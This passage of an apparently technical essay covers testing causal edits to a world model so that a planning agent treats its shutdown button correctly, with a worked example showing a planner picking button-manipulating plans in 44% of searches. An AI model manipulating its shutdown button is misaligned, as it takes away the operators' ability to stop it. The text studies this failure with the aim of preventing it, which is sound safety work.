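- a press at a point in the episode where no fault has ever occurred.

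The mix of situations matters as much as their variety. Resani and Shi trained models to predict the effects of a robot's actions and compared them with controls that had the same data. Models trained on natural sequences of actions made errors 13.5% lower than the control's on new natural sequences, but models trained on actions chosen to hit or miss a block equally often made errors about 6% higher on natural sequences. An edit that works on a neat set of random faults may likewise do worse on the plans an agent considers.

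### Why 99% accuracy is not enough for a planner

A planner picks the highest-scoring plan, so it is more likely to pick plans that the model overrates. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans whose true values are evenly spread between 0 and 10, and the edited model misjudges 1% of them, or 10 plans. Five of these score 1.08 too high because they manipulate the button, and the other five score too low.

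The best of the correctly judged plans scores almost 10. An overrated plan beats it if its true value is above about 8.92, which has a probability of about 0.108. The probability that at least one of the five does so is

1 − 0.892⁵ ≈ 0.44

The planner therefore chooses a manipulative plan in 44% of searches, although such plans make up 0.5% of the options. With 10,000 plans and the same error rate, it does so in more than 99% of searches. The harm in this example is that the agent manipulates the button. It loses little reward, since the chosen plan is nearly as good as the best one.

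World models may well err in this direction. Berger and colleagues found that rollouts systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the real environment, perhaps because the familiar regions the rollouts drifted to were also where the agent did well.

A larger penalty for disobedience does not help if the edited model wrongly predicts that a plan is certain to lead to shutdown. Causal indifference subtracts k times the predicted probability that the system fails to shut down, so when that probability is 0, the penalty is 0 for any k. Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that considers only policies that shut down with probability exactly 1 under do(H = 0). No finite number of tests can establish that an edit is accurate enough for this requirement.

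The test should therefore include the planner. The experimenter lets the planner search with the edited model, then runs the plan it chooses in the simulator with the fault in place. A plan that scored well in the model but badly in the simulator counts as a failure. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a related measure, the "model-exploitation rate", which is the share of a planner's failures where the chosen plan had a high predicted value and a low actual one. For the button, the share of *all* chosen plans that fail this way is more useful, because a planner that rarely fails could still have a model-exploitation rate of 100%.

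Finding no such failure in 300 chosen plans would put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for that planner and that amount of search. A planner that searches ten times as many plans needs a new test.

### Giving the model a button input

An engineer who has a simulator could avoid editing the latent state by giving the world model an extra input that can be set to "down", "up" or "leave alone". During training, the setting would be chosen at random and the simulator would apply it to the button. To evaluate a plan under do(B = 1), the planner would select "down", repeating the input at every step to hold the button in place. The engineer wouldn't need to find how the latent state represents the button.

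*WhatIf* (2026) gives conditions under which predicting from an input is the same as predicting under an intervention on it. The coin toss ensures the two main ones, which are that no unrecorded factor influences both the input and the outcome, and that every setting of the input sometimes occurs in the situations of interest.

An input labelled "button" is no more of an intervention than an image of the button, unless something independent of the operator sets its value. Suppose the engineer feeds in the button positions recorded in ordinary episodes. The operator's worry influences both the position and the phone calls, and the earlier images do not show that worry. The model will therefore learn to predict phone calls in 67% of cases after "down", which is 100% backtracking.

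*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves the point with two small worlds. In both, a hidden cause Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the action A always copies it. The outcome copies A in the first world and Z in the second. The logs are identical, with both actions equally common. But do(A = 1) makes the outcome 1 with certainty in the first world and with probability ½ in the second.

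Do-JEPA offers a way to train such an input. For each saved state, the model predicts the next latent state under an action and under a reference action, usually doing nothing. Its "effect loss" compares the difference between the two predictions with the true difference:

loss = average of ‖predicted difference − true difference‖²

On a task where a robot pushes a block, this reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% compared with a control that trained on the same branches as separate examples. On another pushing task, training with the loss from scratch made ordinary predictions about 52% worse. Using the loss only for a brief period of further training, after the model had finished its normal training, avoided most of this decline.

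Retraining can also do other damage. When Resani and Shi retrained a whole world model with the effect loss, its planner's success rate fell from 94% to 54%. The control fell to 58%, so most of the damage came from the retraining, not the loss. A small add-on to the frozen model kept the rate at 94%, but it improved the predicted effects less, by 5–6%. The add-on processes the situation once with the action and once without it, then adds the difference to the model's prediction. With no action, the difference is exactly zero, so a button input built this way would leave every ordinary prediction unchanged while it was set to "leave alone".

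An explicit input seems better than a latent edit when the engineer can retrain the model and set the button at random. It still has to pass the same tests, except locating the variable and the range check, because a network can learn the wrong effects for an input as easily as for anything else. A latent edit remains useful when nobody can retrain the model, or when nobody thought of making the variable an input until after training.

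### From the simulator to a real button

Nobody can save the state of a real room and rerun it from there. Resani and Shi note that real trials share neither the exact starting state nor the noise, so the differences between them are noisy and may be biased. A company could press its real button at random and record how often the operator phones a colleague. To estimate a rate of 24% to within 2 percentage points, it would need about 1,750 presses, or nearly five years at one a day. It would also have no direct record of worry, which the simulator provides.

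In the simulated room, the operator's mood stays fixed throughout the episode, so any increase in worry is an error. In a real room, a button that goes down by itself might alarm a calm operator, and a correct rollout would show that. The causal model would then need an arrow from the button to later worry, and the test would have to separate this real effect from backtracking. The simulated operator also gives up when the button jams, while a real one may cut the power.

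Real faults also have causes, which can affect the operator too. A storm might both short-circuit the button and worry the operator, and a model that learned from such faults would again connect the button's state with the operator's worry.

In the room, shutdown is a single fact about one machine. Carey and Everitt would ideally want the shutdown of an advanced system to mean that it stops influencing the world and responsibly hands control back to the user. An edit could pass every test in the room even if the model's representation of shutdown left out most of that.

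Finally, a passed test applies only to the trained model that was tested. In the two-disc experiment, each new model needed its own directions and map. If an agent keeps learning, its latent state keeps changing, so the engineer would have to refit the edit and repeat the test after every significant update.
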